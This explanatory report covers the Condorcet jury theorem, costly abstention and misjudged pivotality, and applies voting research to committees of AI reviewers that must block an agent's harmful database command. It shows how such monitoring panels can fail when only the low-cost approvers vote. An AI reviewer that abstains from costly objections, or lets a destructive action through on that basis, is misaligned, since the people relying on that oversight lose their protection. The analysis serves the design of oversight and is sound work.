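# Does majority voting by AI reviewers still find the correct verdict when taking part is costly and influence is misjudged?

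## The jury theorem and what it assumes about a committee

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. It assumes that one option is correct and that each voter picks it with the same probability, above one half, independently of the other voters. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Political theorists have long used the theorem to argue that democracies can decide well even when individual citizens do only slightly better than chance.

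*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) identifies the jury theorem's reasoning in two practices now common among AI developers. In self-consistency, a developer asks one model the same question many times and keeps the most frequent answer. In a judge panel, several models assess another model's output and vote on the verdict.

The theorem assumes that everyone votes. But reviewing an answer or an action takes effort, so a reviewer whose vote seems unlikely to matter has a reason to abstain. If enough reviewers abstain, the remaining votes may no longer reflect the whole committee's views, and the theorem's guarantee may fail.

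### The formula and some numbers

Take *n* voters, with *n* odd so that they cannot tie, and let *p* be the probability that any one of them is right. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P(n,p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* of the *n* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. Larger committees do better, provided that *p* is above one half:

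| Voters | Majority is right, if *p* = 0.6 | Majority is right, if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With *p* at 0.4, the same arithmetic makes a committee of 101 almost sure to be wrong. *Accord* (2026), a design for juries that settle disputes on the Solana blockchain, allows appeals to successively larger panels. These appeals improve the final answer only if the jurors beat chance. If they do worse than chance, each larger panel is more likely to be wrong than the one before it.

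A majority vote needs many voters to be reliable if each voter is only slightly more accurate than chance. If each is right 51% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is correct with probability 0.58, and it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 0.98.

A growing committee's majority becomes almost certain to be correct because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches *p*. If *p* is 0.6, that share approaches 60%, and the chance that it falls below half approaches zero. With 11 voters, the share typically differs from 60% by about 15 percentage points, which is more than the 10-point gap between 60% and half. With 101 voters, it typically differs by only about 5 points.

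Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, points out that mathematicians already knew this law in Condorcet's day. Condorcet added the claim that every enlargement helps, however small the committee. This is because two voters who join an odd-sized committee can change its verdict only if one side led by a single vote and both newcomers vote against that side. They correct a wrong verdict if both are right and spoil a right one if both are wrong. The probabilities of these two events are in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.6, the newcomers correct three wrong verdicts for every two right ones they spoil.

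### Five assumptions

The guarantee rests on five conditions, and each can fail without the others.

1. A correct answer exists. The question must have an answer that does not depend on how the committee votes. Whether a command will delete a customer's records is such a question. Whether the command is "acceptable" becomes one only after somebody has fixed the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces much of the trouble in political votes to ambiguous questions of this sort.

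2. Each voter beats chance. Condorcet gave all voters the same *p*. Later authors showed that the approach to certainty survives if voters are better than chance on average, but a larger committee may then do worse than a smaller one, because the newcomers may be weaker than the existing members. Accuracy also varies with the question. A reviewer who is right about most proposed actions can still be wrong about most of the harmful ones that look routine, and on those a big committee is more reliably wrong than a small one.

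3. Errors are independent. A secret ballot does not secure this, since voters who see the same misleading evidence tend to err together. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a majority vote among three classifiers that share one underlying model and are each about 85% to 87% accurate; together they reached 87.7%, where independent errors would have given about 94%.

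4. Votes are sincere. Each voter backs the option that it judges correct. This can fail even when everyone wants the right verdict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a juror on a panel of nine believes that the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if her eight colleagues split evenly, takes such a split as evidence of innocence, and votes to acquit.

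5. Everyone votes. Nobody abstains, so the votes cast are the views of the whole group.

Authors seldom state the assumption that every member votes. The encyclopedia's version of Condorcet's theorem has two premises about individuals, competence and independence, and mentions turnout only in describing a group whose members each vote for one alternative. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper about voters who copy an opinion leader, does list the assumption, under the name "completeness", meaning that each voter selects exactly one option. Meir and Ghalme (2026), in *On Condorcet’s Jury Theorem with Abstention*, call full turnout an implicit assumption of the theorem and analyze the theorem without it.

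In *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, Meir (2025) also criticizes most of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, for assuming that everyone votes. Full turnout is a reasonable expectation in small, high-stakes votes, such as a trial jury's, but turnout elsewhere is often far lower. Meir cites turnout of 52% to 62% in US presidential elections, 73% on US company boards, and 1% to 14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Even on the boards, which have the highest turnout of the three, more than 3% of decisions would flip if every member voted, according to one estimate Meir cites.

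Low turnout does limited harm if reviewers' opinions don't affect whether they vote. If only 11 of 101 reviewers vote, chosen at random, the majority is right 75% of the time instead of 98%, the same accuracy as a committee of 11. Meir and Ghalme therefore also give a weaker form of the assumption, which requires only that the decision to vote not depend on which option the voter prefers. If 60% of a population of a million favor the better option, a random half could abstain and the risk of a wrong result would still be negligible.

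Abstention is a danger when one side abstains more than the other. If 60% of all voters favor one side, that side still wins when fewer than 20% of all voters abstain, no matter who they are. At 20% or more, the result can depend on who abstains.

### Cost, abstention, pivotality and margin

A reviewer's participation cost is what it gives up by taking part, whether that is effort, computing power or time. Meir and Ghalme take their measure from the calculus of voting, an economic model that Anthony Downs proposed in 1957 and that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook later developed. Let *G* be the burden of voting, *D* the value that the voter places on doing its duty, and *V* the value that it places on a win for its side. The cost is then

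$$c=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{G-D}{V}\right\}$$

Suppose that writing an objection takes a reviewer 4 units of effort, a sense of duty offsets 1 of those units, and winning is worth 10. The participation cost is the remaining 3 units divided by 10, or 0.3. If duty outweighs the effort, the cost is zero. Because the cost is a share of what winning is worth, a reviewer can compare it directly with the probability that their vote decides the matter. At a cost of 0.3, voting is worthwhile only if that probability is at least 30%.

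A reviewer who abstains votes for neither verdict, and only the votes cast count toward the majority.

Pivotality is the probability that one reviewer's vote changes the committee's verdict. In a committee of 11 where everyone votes and each member is right with probability 0.6, one member's vote settles the verdict only if the other ten split five to five, which happens about 20% of the time. In a committee of 101, the other hundred must split evenly, which happens about 1% of the time. A reviewer deciding whether to take part will rarely know this probability and must estimate it, and the estimate may be far off.

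The margin is the expected lead of one side divided by the expected number of votes cast. If 60 reviewers are expected to vote one way and 40 the other, the margin is 0.2. If half of each side abstains, the expected vote is 30 to 20 and the margin is still 0.2. A committee can therefore lose many voters without any change in its margin, but losing a few from only one side can reduce the margin to zero.

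The margin is the one expected before the vote, and the actual count can be much closer. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how much a close count should lower an observer's confidence. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes. If the count is 8 to 6, the probability drops to 0.845. That is still high, but the calculation assumes that all 14 advisers voted. If some could have abstained, a narrow count may reflect which advisers chose to vote rather than how all 14 judged the question.

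### A committee that must block an action

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, proposes to run a command on a company's live database. A committee of reviewers must approve or block it by majority vote. The command would do serious damage, so blocking is the correct verdict. Each reviewer forms a private view independently, and 60% of reviewers favour blocking.

The two votes differ in what they demand. Approving costs nothing. Blocking requires a written case against the action, and the cost of writing one varies from reviewer to reviewer. For one objector in six it is zero, perhaps because that reviewer has the argument ready or feels a strong duty to object. For the other five in six, costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The committee as a whole looks like this:

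| Reviewers | Share of the committee | Participation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Favour approving | 40% | 0 |
| Favour blocking, case costs nothing | 10% | 0 |
| Favour blocking, case is costly | 50% | evenly spread from 0 to 1 |

An even spread means that equal ranges of cost contain equal numbers of reviewers. For example, objectors with costs between 0 and 0.2 make up 10% of the committee, and so do those with costs between 0.8 and 1.

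The numbers come from Meir and Ghalme's simulation of an election between two candidates. This report adds the database, the reviewers and the written case as an illustration. In Meir and Ghalme's model, a voter gains when its preferred candidate wins, and anyone who votes does so sincerely. Likewise, each reviewer in the committee wants its own verdict to win and never votes for the other one.

Real committees of AI reviewers do not always use majority rule. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs computer simulations of materials. Two critics, both copies of the language model GPT-5, read the full record of each subtask, and each votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. One Reject vote sends the work back for revision, and one Malicious vote fails it. A single critic can therefore stop the work, which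 no member of a large committee can do alone under majority rule.

If every reviewer in the database example votes, whatever the cost, the expected vote is 60% to 40% for the correct side, a margin of 0.2, and the formula applies with *p* = 0.6. A committee of 101 blocks the command with probability 0.98. With 1,001 reviewers, the chance that the command goes through is below one in a billion. Costs don't affect the verdict as long as nobody abstains, even though voting is costly for five in six objectors and for none of the reviewers who favour approval.

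## Costly participation when reviewers judge their influence correctly

The objectors on the database committee don't have to write their cases. A reviewer that can abstain will weigh the work of writing one against what its vote is likely to achieve. We assume for now that every reviewer knows exactly how likely its vote is to change the verdict (its pivotality).

### The calculus of voting

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, assumed that citizens vote for whichever party they expect to benefit them more. But the benefit mostly depends on how everyone else votes, so a citizen who reasons this way must also ask whether voting is worth the trouble. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, developed the comparison into a rule. In the notation of Meir and Ghalme, a person votes if

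$$pV+D\ge G$$

Here *p* is the voter's pivotality, whereas in the jury formula it was accuracy. As before, *V* is the value of a win, *D* the value of doing one's duty and *G* the burden of voting. For a citizen, the burden includes getting information and going to the polls, and for a reviewer it includes reading the agent's plan and writing the objection. The voter gets *D* and bears *G* whatever the result. The vote secures *V* only if it changes the result, so *p* multiplies only *V*.

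Moving *D* to the other side and dividing by *V* leaves *p* on one side and the participation cost *c* = *D*/*V* on the other, so a reviewer should vote whenever *c* is no greater than *p*. Raising the stakes lowers *c*, but may not lower it enough to make voting worthwhile. If *c* is 0.3 when winning is worth 10, it falls to 0.03 when winning is worth 100, and the reviewer should still abstain if its vote has less than a 3% chance of mattering.

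### How quickly ties become rare

Meir and Ghalme treat a vote as pivotal when the other votes are exactly tied. (A vote can also matter by creating a tie, but in a large committee the difference is negligible.) Let *n* be the number of other voters, an even number, and let *m* be the margin. Each of them votes for the leading side with probability (1 + *m*)/2, so the chance of a tie is

$$\binom{n}{n/2}\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right)^{n/2}\left(\frac{1-m}{2}\right)^{n/2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\left(1-m^{2}\right)^{n/2}$$

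The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. If support is even, *m* is zero and only the square root remains, so having a hundred times as many voters makes a tie ten times less likely. If support is uneven, the second factor is a number below one raised to a power that grows with *n*, so the chance of a tie falls exponentially. Each additional vote cuts the second factor by 2% at a margin of 0.2 and by 20% at a margin of 0.6.

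The table gives the chance that everyone else's votes tie, if all of them vote:

| Committee | Support 50–50 | Support 51–49 | Support 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 27% | 23% |
| 101 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 10,001 | 0.80% | 0.11% | about 2 in 10⁹¹ |

In the smaller committees, a tie is almost as likely with 51–49 support as with even support. Among 100 other voters, the expected lead is only 2 votes, and chance typically moves it by about 10. Among 10,000, the expected lead is 200 and chance typically moves it by about 100, so a tie is seven times less likely than with even support.

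Ties can become exponentially rare even when voters aren't identical. Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry*, derive the rate for independent voters who each have their own probability of choosing a given side. The decline is still exponential if the average of those probabilities stays away from one half.

### The paradox of voting

In a committee of 10,001, then, a vote has at most a 0.8% chance of breaking a tie, and that is when support is perfectly even. Any reviewer with a cost of 0.01 should therefore abstain. In an electorate of millions, almost everyone should abstain unless voting costs them practically nothing. This is the paradox of voting. Riker and Ordeshook summarize earlier writers' conclusion that casting a vote usually costs more than the voter can expect to gain from it.

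Downs applied the same reasoning to the effort of becoming informed. In a passage that DBx (2017) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, he observes that citizens benefit from a well-informed electorate whether or not they are informed themselves. Each therefore has a motive to leave the studying to others, and the election then fails to reflect what people would want if they had studied. A reviewer who did the same would vote without reading the agent's plan.

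Universal abstention is no way out of the paradox, since if nobody voted, a single vote would decide everything and most people would want to cast it. What the theory needs is an equilibrium, a cost cutoff that reproduces itself. The reviewers below the cutoff vote, and their votes produce a turnout and a margin at which pivotality equals the cutoff. To find one, Meir and Ghalme use support functions. For each verdict, the support function gives the share of all reviewers who favour that verdict and have a cost of at most *c*. In the database committee, with A for blocking and B for approving,

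$$s_A(c)=0.1+0.5c,\qquad s_B(c)=0.4$$

Suppose the committee has 101 members and all of them plan to vote. For any one member, the chance that the other 100 tie is about 1%, so objectors with costs above 0.01 drop out, which is nearly all of those with positive costs. About 40% of the committee is now expected to vote for approval and 10.5% for blocking. The chance of a tie is then roughly three in a million, and the few remaining objectors with positive costs drop out too. The cost cutoff for voting settles at about 0.000002.

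Meir and Ghalme call an equilibrium trivial if its cutoff approaches zero as the committee grows, so that only zero-cost voters remain. They prove two results about trivial equilibria, both for pivotality that vanishes, meaning that it falls to zero at any positive margin as the number of votes increases. Pivotality vanishes strongly if it also falls to zero when a tie is expected, as the true probability of being pivotal does in the 50–50 column.

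- Proposition 6: if pivotality vanishes and the two sides have unequal shares of zero-cost voters, a trivial equilibrium exists.
- Proposition 7: if pivotality vanishes strongly and at least some voters have zero cost, every equilibrium is trivial.

The argument for Proposition 7 is by contradiction. Suppose the cutoff stayed above 0.05 however large the committee became. The zero-cost voters alone would make the number of votes grow without limit, so the chance of a tie would eventually fall below 0.05, even if support were evenly split. Reviewers at the cutoff would then prefer to abstain, so that cutoff could not be an equilibrium. The same argument applies to every other positive number.

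Proposition 6 requires unequal zero-cost shares because the inequality keeps the margin positive when almost nobody else votes. With equal shares, the expected vote would be close to a tie, and some kinds of inaccurate estimate could lead voters with higher costs to keep voting.

At a trivial equilibrium, the side with more zero-cost voters wins with probability approaching one, whatever the rest of the population thinks. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Ghalme and Meir, 2024), an earlier version of the work, calls these voters core supporters. In the database committee, 40% of all members are core supporters of running the command and 10% are core supporters of blocking it. Four in five votes are therefore for running it, although 60% of reviewers are against it.

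With 101 reviewers, the committee blocks the command about two times in a million, compared with 98% of the time if everyone votes. In a committee of 11, ties are common enough that the cutoff is about 0.09. If a coin settles ties, this committee blocks the command about 12% of the time, compared with 75% under full turnout. So enlarging the committee makes the correct verdict less likely, even though each reviewer is right 60% of the time and none misjudges its influence.

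The objectors would do better if they could all commit to voting. Their average cost of voting is about 0.42 of what winning is worth. If they all voted in the committee of 101, they would win 98% of the time, for an average net gain of about 0.56. But if the others all vote, any objector with a cost of 0.3 has an incentive to abstain, because that saves the 0.3 and reduces its side's chance of winning only slightly.

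### When both sides face costs

The example puts objectors at a disadvantage, since approval is free and most objections are costly. *A Unified Analysis of Rational Voting with Private Values and Group-Specific Costs* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2010) analyzes a more general election between two groups with opposed preferences. Each voter knows its own side and cost of voting, and the distribution of costs may differ between the groups. A coin toss settles ties, so a vote can help its side either by breaking a tie, which raises the side's chance of winning from one half to one, or by creating a tie, which raises it from zero to one half.

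Taylor and Yildirim find that when one group is larger but costs have the same distribution in both, members of the smaller group vote at a strictly higher rate. The smaller group is more often one vote behind, so each of its votes is more likely to create a tie. Salat Tramuns (2024) works through the proofs in *Costly Voting Models* and calls this the underdog effect. The effect shrinks the majority's lead but can't reverse it. If the minority were expected to cast as many votes as the majority, its votes would be no more pivotal, so its members would have no reason to vote at a higher rate. At equal rates, the larger group would be expected to cast more votes.

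Among the reviewers who vote on the database command, the objectors are more likely to lose. With 101 reviewers, a vote to block is about twice as likely to change the verdict as a vote to approve. This difference doesn't help the objectors, because the probabilities are only one or two in a million.

Taylor and Yildirim show that the underdog effect makes the outcome in large electorates depend entirely on the lowest-cost voters in each group. Their model assumes that voting is costly for everyone. If turnout grew without limit, pivotality would fall below even the lowest cost and nobody would vote, so the expected number of votes must stay finite no matter how many people are eligible.

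If the lowest cost of voting is 0.05 in both groups, the equations that Salat Tramuns sets out give an expected turnout of about 32 votes per side, whether the electorate has a million members or a hundred million. Each side wins half the time, even if 90% of the population supports one of them. Enlarging the electorate therefore no longer reliably helps the majority, and Salat Tramuns proves that at infinitely many sizes, adding one voter lowers the majority's chance of winning.

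The balance disappears when the two sides have different lowest costs. If the lowest cost is 0.05 for approvers and 0.17 for objectors, no objector votes in a large electorate, and the expected turnout is about 2.3 votes, all for approval. The objectors still win about 5% of the time, because there is a 10% chance that nobody votes, and they then win the coin toss half the time.

The even contest thus requires equal lowest costs on both sides and no bloc of people with zero voting cost. The database committee meets only the first condition. Both sides have members with zero cost, but those members make up fixed shares of the committee, 40% and 10%, so turnout grows with the committee and the larger bloc wins.

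*No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) shows that evenly matched contests can also arise when some people always vote. In its model, the always-voters are a random cross-section of the electorate, and everyone else faces the same cost of voting. If that cost is negligible, everyone votes and the majority prevails. If it is high, only the always-voters take part, and the majority still prevails because they resemble the whole electorate. At intermediate costs, there can be an equilibrium in which each side is equally likely to win. Supporters of both sides are then indifferent between voting and abstaining. Since they face the same cost, their votes must be equally likely to be pivotal, which happens only if the two sides expect the same number of votes.

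Suppose roughly 100 reviewers split 60 to 40 and a quarter of each side always votes, which gives the majority 15 certain votes against 10. If 5 of the other 45 majority supporters and 10 of the other 30 minority supporters also vote, each side has 20 votes and the verdict is a coin toss. In the model this is an equilibrium at a cost of about 0.063, and coin-toss equilibria exist for all costs between about 0.045 and 0.073. Gersbach and colleagues find that every cost level also has an equilibrium in which the majority wins, so a middling cost does not make the coin toss inevitable. The middling range also moves down as the electorate grows, because ties become rarer, so any fixed cost eventually counts as high.

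In both their high-cost case and the database committee, only the always-voters end up taking part, but the verdicts are opposite. The always-voters get the question right when they are a cross-section of the committee and wrong when they are mostly approvers.

### People vote anyway

An obvious objection to the theory is that more than half of eligible Americans vote in presidential elections, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is tiny.

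The usual reply invokes the duty term *D*. If *D* is at least as large as *G*, a citizen's participation cost is zero and the chance of being pivotal no longer matters. High turnout is then compatible with a trivial equilibrium, as in the database committee, where half the members vote.

Critics complained that this makes the theory a tautology, because the theorist adds whatever motive makes voting rational. Ordeshook (2006), in a commentary also titled *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, answers that the complaint is selective, since nobody calls it a tautology to say that people go to restaurants to satisfy their hunger. Duty may be as real a motive as hunger, but we can check whether people are hungry without watching who enters the restaurant. If the only evidence of a voter's sense of duty is that they voted, then *D* can explain any turnout.

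Duty alone does not ensure the correct verdict either, because it matters who feels it. Suppose every reviewer on the database committee feels the same extra duty, measured as a share of what winning is worth. An extra duty of 0.2 raises the zero-cost objectors to 20% of the committee, which is still half the number of approvers. Zero-cost objectors outnumber zero-cost approvers only when the extra duty exceeds 0.6.

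The results of real elections also depend on who turns out. Kawai, Toyama and Watanabe (2019) estimate that the 2004 US presidential election gave disproportionate weight to people with low voting costs and intense preferences, while young, low-income and minority voters were underrepresented. They also estimate that the Democrats would have won a majority of the electoral votes if every eligible voter had taken part.

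The effect is milder in shareholder votes at US companies. *Free riders and Underdogs*, which uses data from 2003 to 2011, distinguishes regular voters from discretionary ones. Discretionary voters who agree with the majority of the regulars turn out less, and those who disagree turn out more. This makes the minority's recorded support 21% higher on average than its support among all shareholders, but the estimated probability that it reverses the outcome the whole shareholder base would prefer is only 3.7%.

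A sense of duty that stays the same from one election to the next also can't explain why turnout varies with the closeness of a race. Ordeshook recalls that he and Riker set out to show that people respond rationally to an election's competitiveness, and he concedes that their data were weak. Meir and Ghalme cite better, later evidence from laboratory experiments by David Levine and Thomas Palfrey, in which people abstained more when the margin was wide and when the group was large, as the calculus of voting predicts. They also cite evidence that narrow margins go with higher turnout in real elections. In a large electorate, the true chance of casting the deciding vote is too small to explain much of this pattern, so people who respond to a close race there may believe that their votes matter more than they do.

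## Ways of misjudging one's influence

In a committee of 10,001 that splits 60 to 40, a reviewer's chance of casting the deciding vote (its pivotality) is effectively zero. A reviewer who believes the chance is 5% will write an objection that costs up to 0.05, while one who knows the true figure will abstain. Meir and Ghalme keep the rule that a reviewer votes if its cost is no greater than its pivotality, but they replace the true pivotality with the reviewer's estimate of it.

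Meir and Ghalme write this belief, the perceived pivotality, as a function *p*(*n*, *m*), where *n* is the expected number of votes and *m* the expected margin. It must lie between 0 and 1, have no jumps, and fall as *n* or *m* increases, except where it is flat at its maximum. Reviewers can therefore badly misjudge their influence, but they still know that it is smaller in a large or lopsided vote. Meir and Ghalme also assume that all reviewers share one function. An equilibrium still exists if each reviewer has its own, but they leave open what such equilibria look like.

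### Three classes of belief

For large committees, it matters less how wrong the belief is at any one size than what happens to it as the number of votes grows without limit:

| Class of perceived pivotality | If reviewers expect one side to lead | If reviewers expect a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly vanishing | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| Weakly vanishing | Falls to zero | Never drops below a fixed level *q* |
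| Not vanishing | Stays above zero, at least for narrow leads | Never drops below a fixed level *q* |

No other combination is possible. Reviewers think their vote is most likely to be decisive when they expect a tie, so a belief in one's influence that persists when one side is expected to lead must also persist when a tie is expected.

An estimate that is always ten times too high still vanishes strongly, as the accurate estimate does. With even support, a reviewer who makes this mistake estimates an 8% chance that its vote decides the verdict among 10,000 votes, but only 0.8% among a million. Proposition 7 therefore still applies, and in a very large committee only the zero-cost reviewers vote. To keep other reviewers voting, the factor by which they overestimate their influence has to grow with the committee.

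### Three rules for judging influence

Meir and Ghalme give three examples of how reviewers might arrive at such beliefs.

**Judging from a sample.** Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 2003 that voters judge an election from a small random sample of other voters. In Meir and Ghalme's version, a reviewer looks at *K* colleagues and treats them as the whole committee. If it looks at 20 and expects half of them to vote, it calculates the chance that 10 votes tie, which is 25% if support is even and 20% if support is 60–40. The calculation doesn't use the committee's size, so the estimate doesn't shrink toward zero as the committee grows.

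This changes if the sample grows with the committee. A reviewer who looks at a tenth of the votes sees 10 votes in a committee of 100 and 1,000 in a committee of 10,000, and its estimate at even support falls from 25% to 2.5%. If the sample grows more slowly, the estimate falls more slowly, but it is still strongly vanishing as long as the sample grows without limit.

**Treating larger votes as more important.** Here the reviewer makes no mistake about its influence, but it cares more about winning when the committee is larger, perhaps because larger committees settle matters that affect more people. If the value of winning is *V* · *f*(*N*) in a committee of *N*, the reviewer votes when

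$$p\,V f(N)+D\ge G,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\,f(N)\ge\frac{G-D}{V}$$

The growing stakes therefore have the same effect as multiplying pivotality by *f*(*N*). Meir and Ghalme treat this product, capped at *q*, as the perceived pivotality.

Its class depends on how quickly the stakes grow:

- If they grow more slowly than √*N*, they can't make up for the falling chance of a tie, and the product vanishes strongly.
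- If they grow like √*N* or faster, the product holds up at an expected tie. It still falls to zero when one side leads, because the chance of a tie then falls exponentially. This is weakly vanishing pivotality, and it includes stakes that grow in proportion to the committee.
- If they grow exponentially, the product need not vanish even when one side leads.

Ghalme and Meir note that growing importance is a familiar answer to the paradox of voting, but that importance would have to grow exponentially to explain high turnout in general. In *Altruism and Voting*, Evren (2012) uses a model of altruistic voters to predict substantial turnout in electorates of any size, without appealing to civic duty.

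**Using a rule of thumb.** A reviewer may know only roughly how many votes to expect and how close the split is, and combine the two numbers directly:

$$p(n,m)=\min\left\{q,\ \frac{1}{m^{\alpha}n^{\beta}}\right\}$$

The positive exponents α and β set how strongly the estimate depends on margin and on size. At an expected tie, *m* is zero, so the fraction is infinite and the estimate equals the cap *q*. At any other margin, the estimate falls to zero as the number of votes increases. The rule is therefore weakly vanishing for all positive α and β.

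Since margins are below one, a larger α makes the estimate larger. With 10,000 votes, a margin of 0.2 and β at ½, the estimate is 5% if α is 1 and 25% if α is 2 (provided *q* is at least that high). A larger β makes the estimate smaller. The balance between the exponents determines whether a near-tied vote is reliable. Ghalme and Meir consider α = 1 and β = ½ a particularly natural choice, because the estimate then falls with the number of votes at the same 1/√*n* rate as the true chance of a tie when support is even.

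The next table compares the rules, with *q* set at 0.8 for the last two rows:

| How the reviewer judges | Even split, 100 votes | Even split, 10,000 votes | 60–40, 100 votes | 60–40, 10,000 votes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 8% | 0.8% | 1% | near 0 | Strongly vanishing |
| From a tenth of the votes | 25% | 2.5% | 20% | near 0 | Strongly vanishing |
| From 10 votes | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% | Not vanishing |
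| Accurately, but stakes grow like √*n* | 80% | 80% | 10% | near 0 | Weakly vanishing |
| Rule of thumb, α = 1, β = ½ | 80% | 80% | 50% | 5% | Weakly vanishing |

Suppose all 101 reviewers on the database committee plan to vote, and each uses the rule of thumb to judge their influence. Each estimates about a 50% chance that their vote matters, so objectors with costs up to 0.5 are still willing to write their case. As a result, 35% of the committee is willing to vote for blocking, compared with 10.5% under the accurate estimate.

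### What people believe about their own votes

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits (2008) asked people to estimate their own influence. In each session, 20 participants formed two teams of 10 and played 20 rounds. Each participant could buy a token for $0.18 in every round, and each member of the team with more tokens won $1. A coin tossed beforehand determined which team would win a tie. The instructions never mentioned voting, so that civic duty wouldn't affect the decision. In four of the seven sessions, before deciding whether to buy, participants stated the probability that their own choice would decide the round, and they earned up to $0.10 for accuracy.

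The average answer was 33%, but participants' choices were decisive about 15% of the time. The gap narrowed with experience, and in one session, where decisive rounds were rare, it had closed by the last two rounds. *An experimental test of the pivotal voter model* (Labbé St-Vincent, 2013) used a different design and also found that the overestimate does not disappear completely.

A token cost 0.18 of the prize, so participants should have bought one whenever they put their chance of deciding the round above 18%. Among those above that threshold, 52% bought a token, compared with 40% of those below it. Duffy and Tavits also estimate the effect of this belief while holding other things fixed, such as what the participant did in the previous round. The probability of buying rises from 15% for participants certain they would not be decisive to 34% for those certain they would be, who should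 always have bought.

Participants had little incentive to improve, since they earned about as much as they would have if everyone had played the equilibrium. Duffy and Tavits show that people overestimate their influence in a group of 20, but they did not vary the size of the group, so we can't infer from their results which of the three classes human beliefs belong to.

Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, did vary the size of the electorate. According to Wikisum's *Palfrey*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, their electorates had 3, 9, 27 or 51 members, and either split almost evenly or gave one side two-thirds of the voters. Turnout was lower in large or lopsided votes, as mentioned earlier, but compared with the equilibrium prediction, too few people voted in small electorates and too many in large ones.

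Too much voting in large groups is what one would expect from people whose sense of influence shrinks too slowly. But Levine and Palfrey explain it by noise. In their account, people vote more often when voting pays more, but not every time it pays and sometimes when it doesn't. Duffy and Tavits write the probability of voting in such a model as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(c-p)}}$$

where λ measures how closely people follow their interests, and they report Levine and Palfrey's estimate of λ as 7. At that value, a person with a cost of 0.1 and no influence whatever still votes 33% of the time. Turnout alone therefore can't show that people overestimate their influence.

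Later experiments also found that closeness matters, but they raise a different difficulty, which is that people seem to vote more when their side is ahead. Großer and Schram (2008) found very high turnout when polls showed equal support. Faravelli, Kalayci and Pimienta (2019), in *Costly voting*, recruited 1,200 people online for elections with 30 or 300 voters. In the large elections, turnout was higher when the race was closer, but when it was lopsided, the majority voted at a higher rate than the minority. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, likewise found that people were more likely to vote the larger the lead they predicted for their own side.

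Neither result fits *p*(*n*, *m*), which depends on the size of the lead but not on who has it. An objector who expects to lose 60–40 and an approver who expects to win 60–40 have the same perceived pivotality in Meir and Ghalme's model. If reviewers behaved like the people in these experiments, the objector would be more likely than the approver to abstain.

### Poll information in real elections

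The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from two field experiments on US elections for governor. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 6,700 registered voters in 13 states in 2010. They showed each voter a real recent poll from their state, chosen at random to be either the closest or the most lopsided. The average lead was 2.3 percentage points in the close polls and 16.3 in the lopsided ones.

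Before seeing a poll, most respondents greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result. The median answer was 10% for a margin below 100 votes and 20% for a margin below 1,000. Of 835 contested elections for governor since 1950, one had a margin below 100 votes and nine below 1,000. Among respondents with a master's degree or doctorate, the median answers were still 5% and 10%.

Seeing the close poll instead of the lopsided one reduced the predicted lead by about 2.8 points and raised the perceived chance of a margin below 100 votes by about 2.5 points. But turnout in official records was about the same, at 71.9% among people who saw the close poll and 72.1% among those who saw the lopsided one.

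In 2014, Gerber and colleagues repeated the test with postcards to about 125,000 people in seven states. Turnout was 53.8% among people shown a close poll and 53.5% among those shown a lopsided one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an effect above 0.8 points. There was also no detectable difference between postcards that predicted a small electorate and those that predicted a large one. The researchers did not measure beliefs this time, so they have to assume that the postcards changed beliefs much as the survey did.

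These results weaken the suggestion that turnout rises in close elections because voters overestimate their influence. Gerber and colleagues calculate that perceived closeness accounts for at most 13% of the link between close races and turnout. They suspect that most of the rest comes from campaigns and parties working harder when a race is close, though they have no direct evidence of this. Meir and Ghalme cite the 2020 version of the study as evidence that people overestimate their chance of being pivotal. The study does show this, but its turnout results do not support the other half of their model, in which a higher estimate leads more people to vote.

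The turnout results don't refute that half either, because the change in perceived influence may have been tiny. Gerber and colleagues estimate that a voter's chance of being pivotal is roughly 1 in 100 if the margin is below 100 votes. Voters who see a 10% chance of such a margin therefore perceive a 0.1% chance of being pivotal. That is about eighty times the chance implied by past elections, but it justifies voting only if the cost of voting is very small. The close poll raised the perceived chance by a further 0.025 percentage points.

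Gerber and colleagues calibrate a simple model, which predicts that the changes in belief would have raised turnout by 5 to 7 points. Any such prediction depends on how many people have costs just above the old cutoff. If costs were spread as they are on the database committee, an increase of 0.025 points would bring in about one reviewer in 8,000, too few for either experiment to detect.

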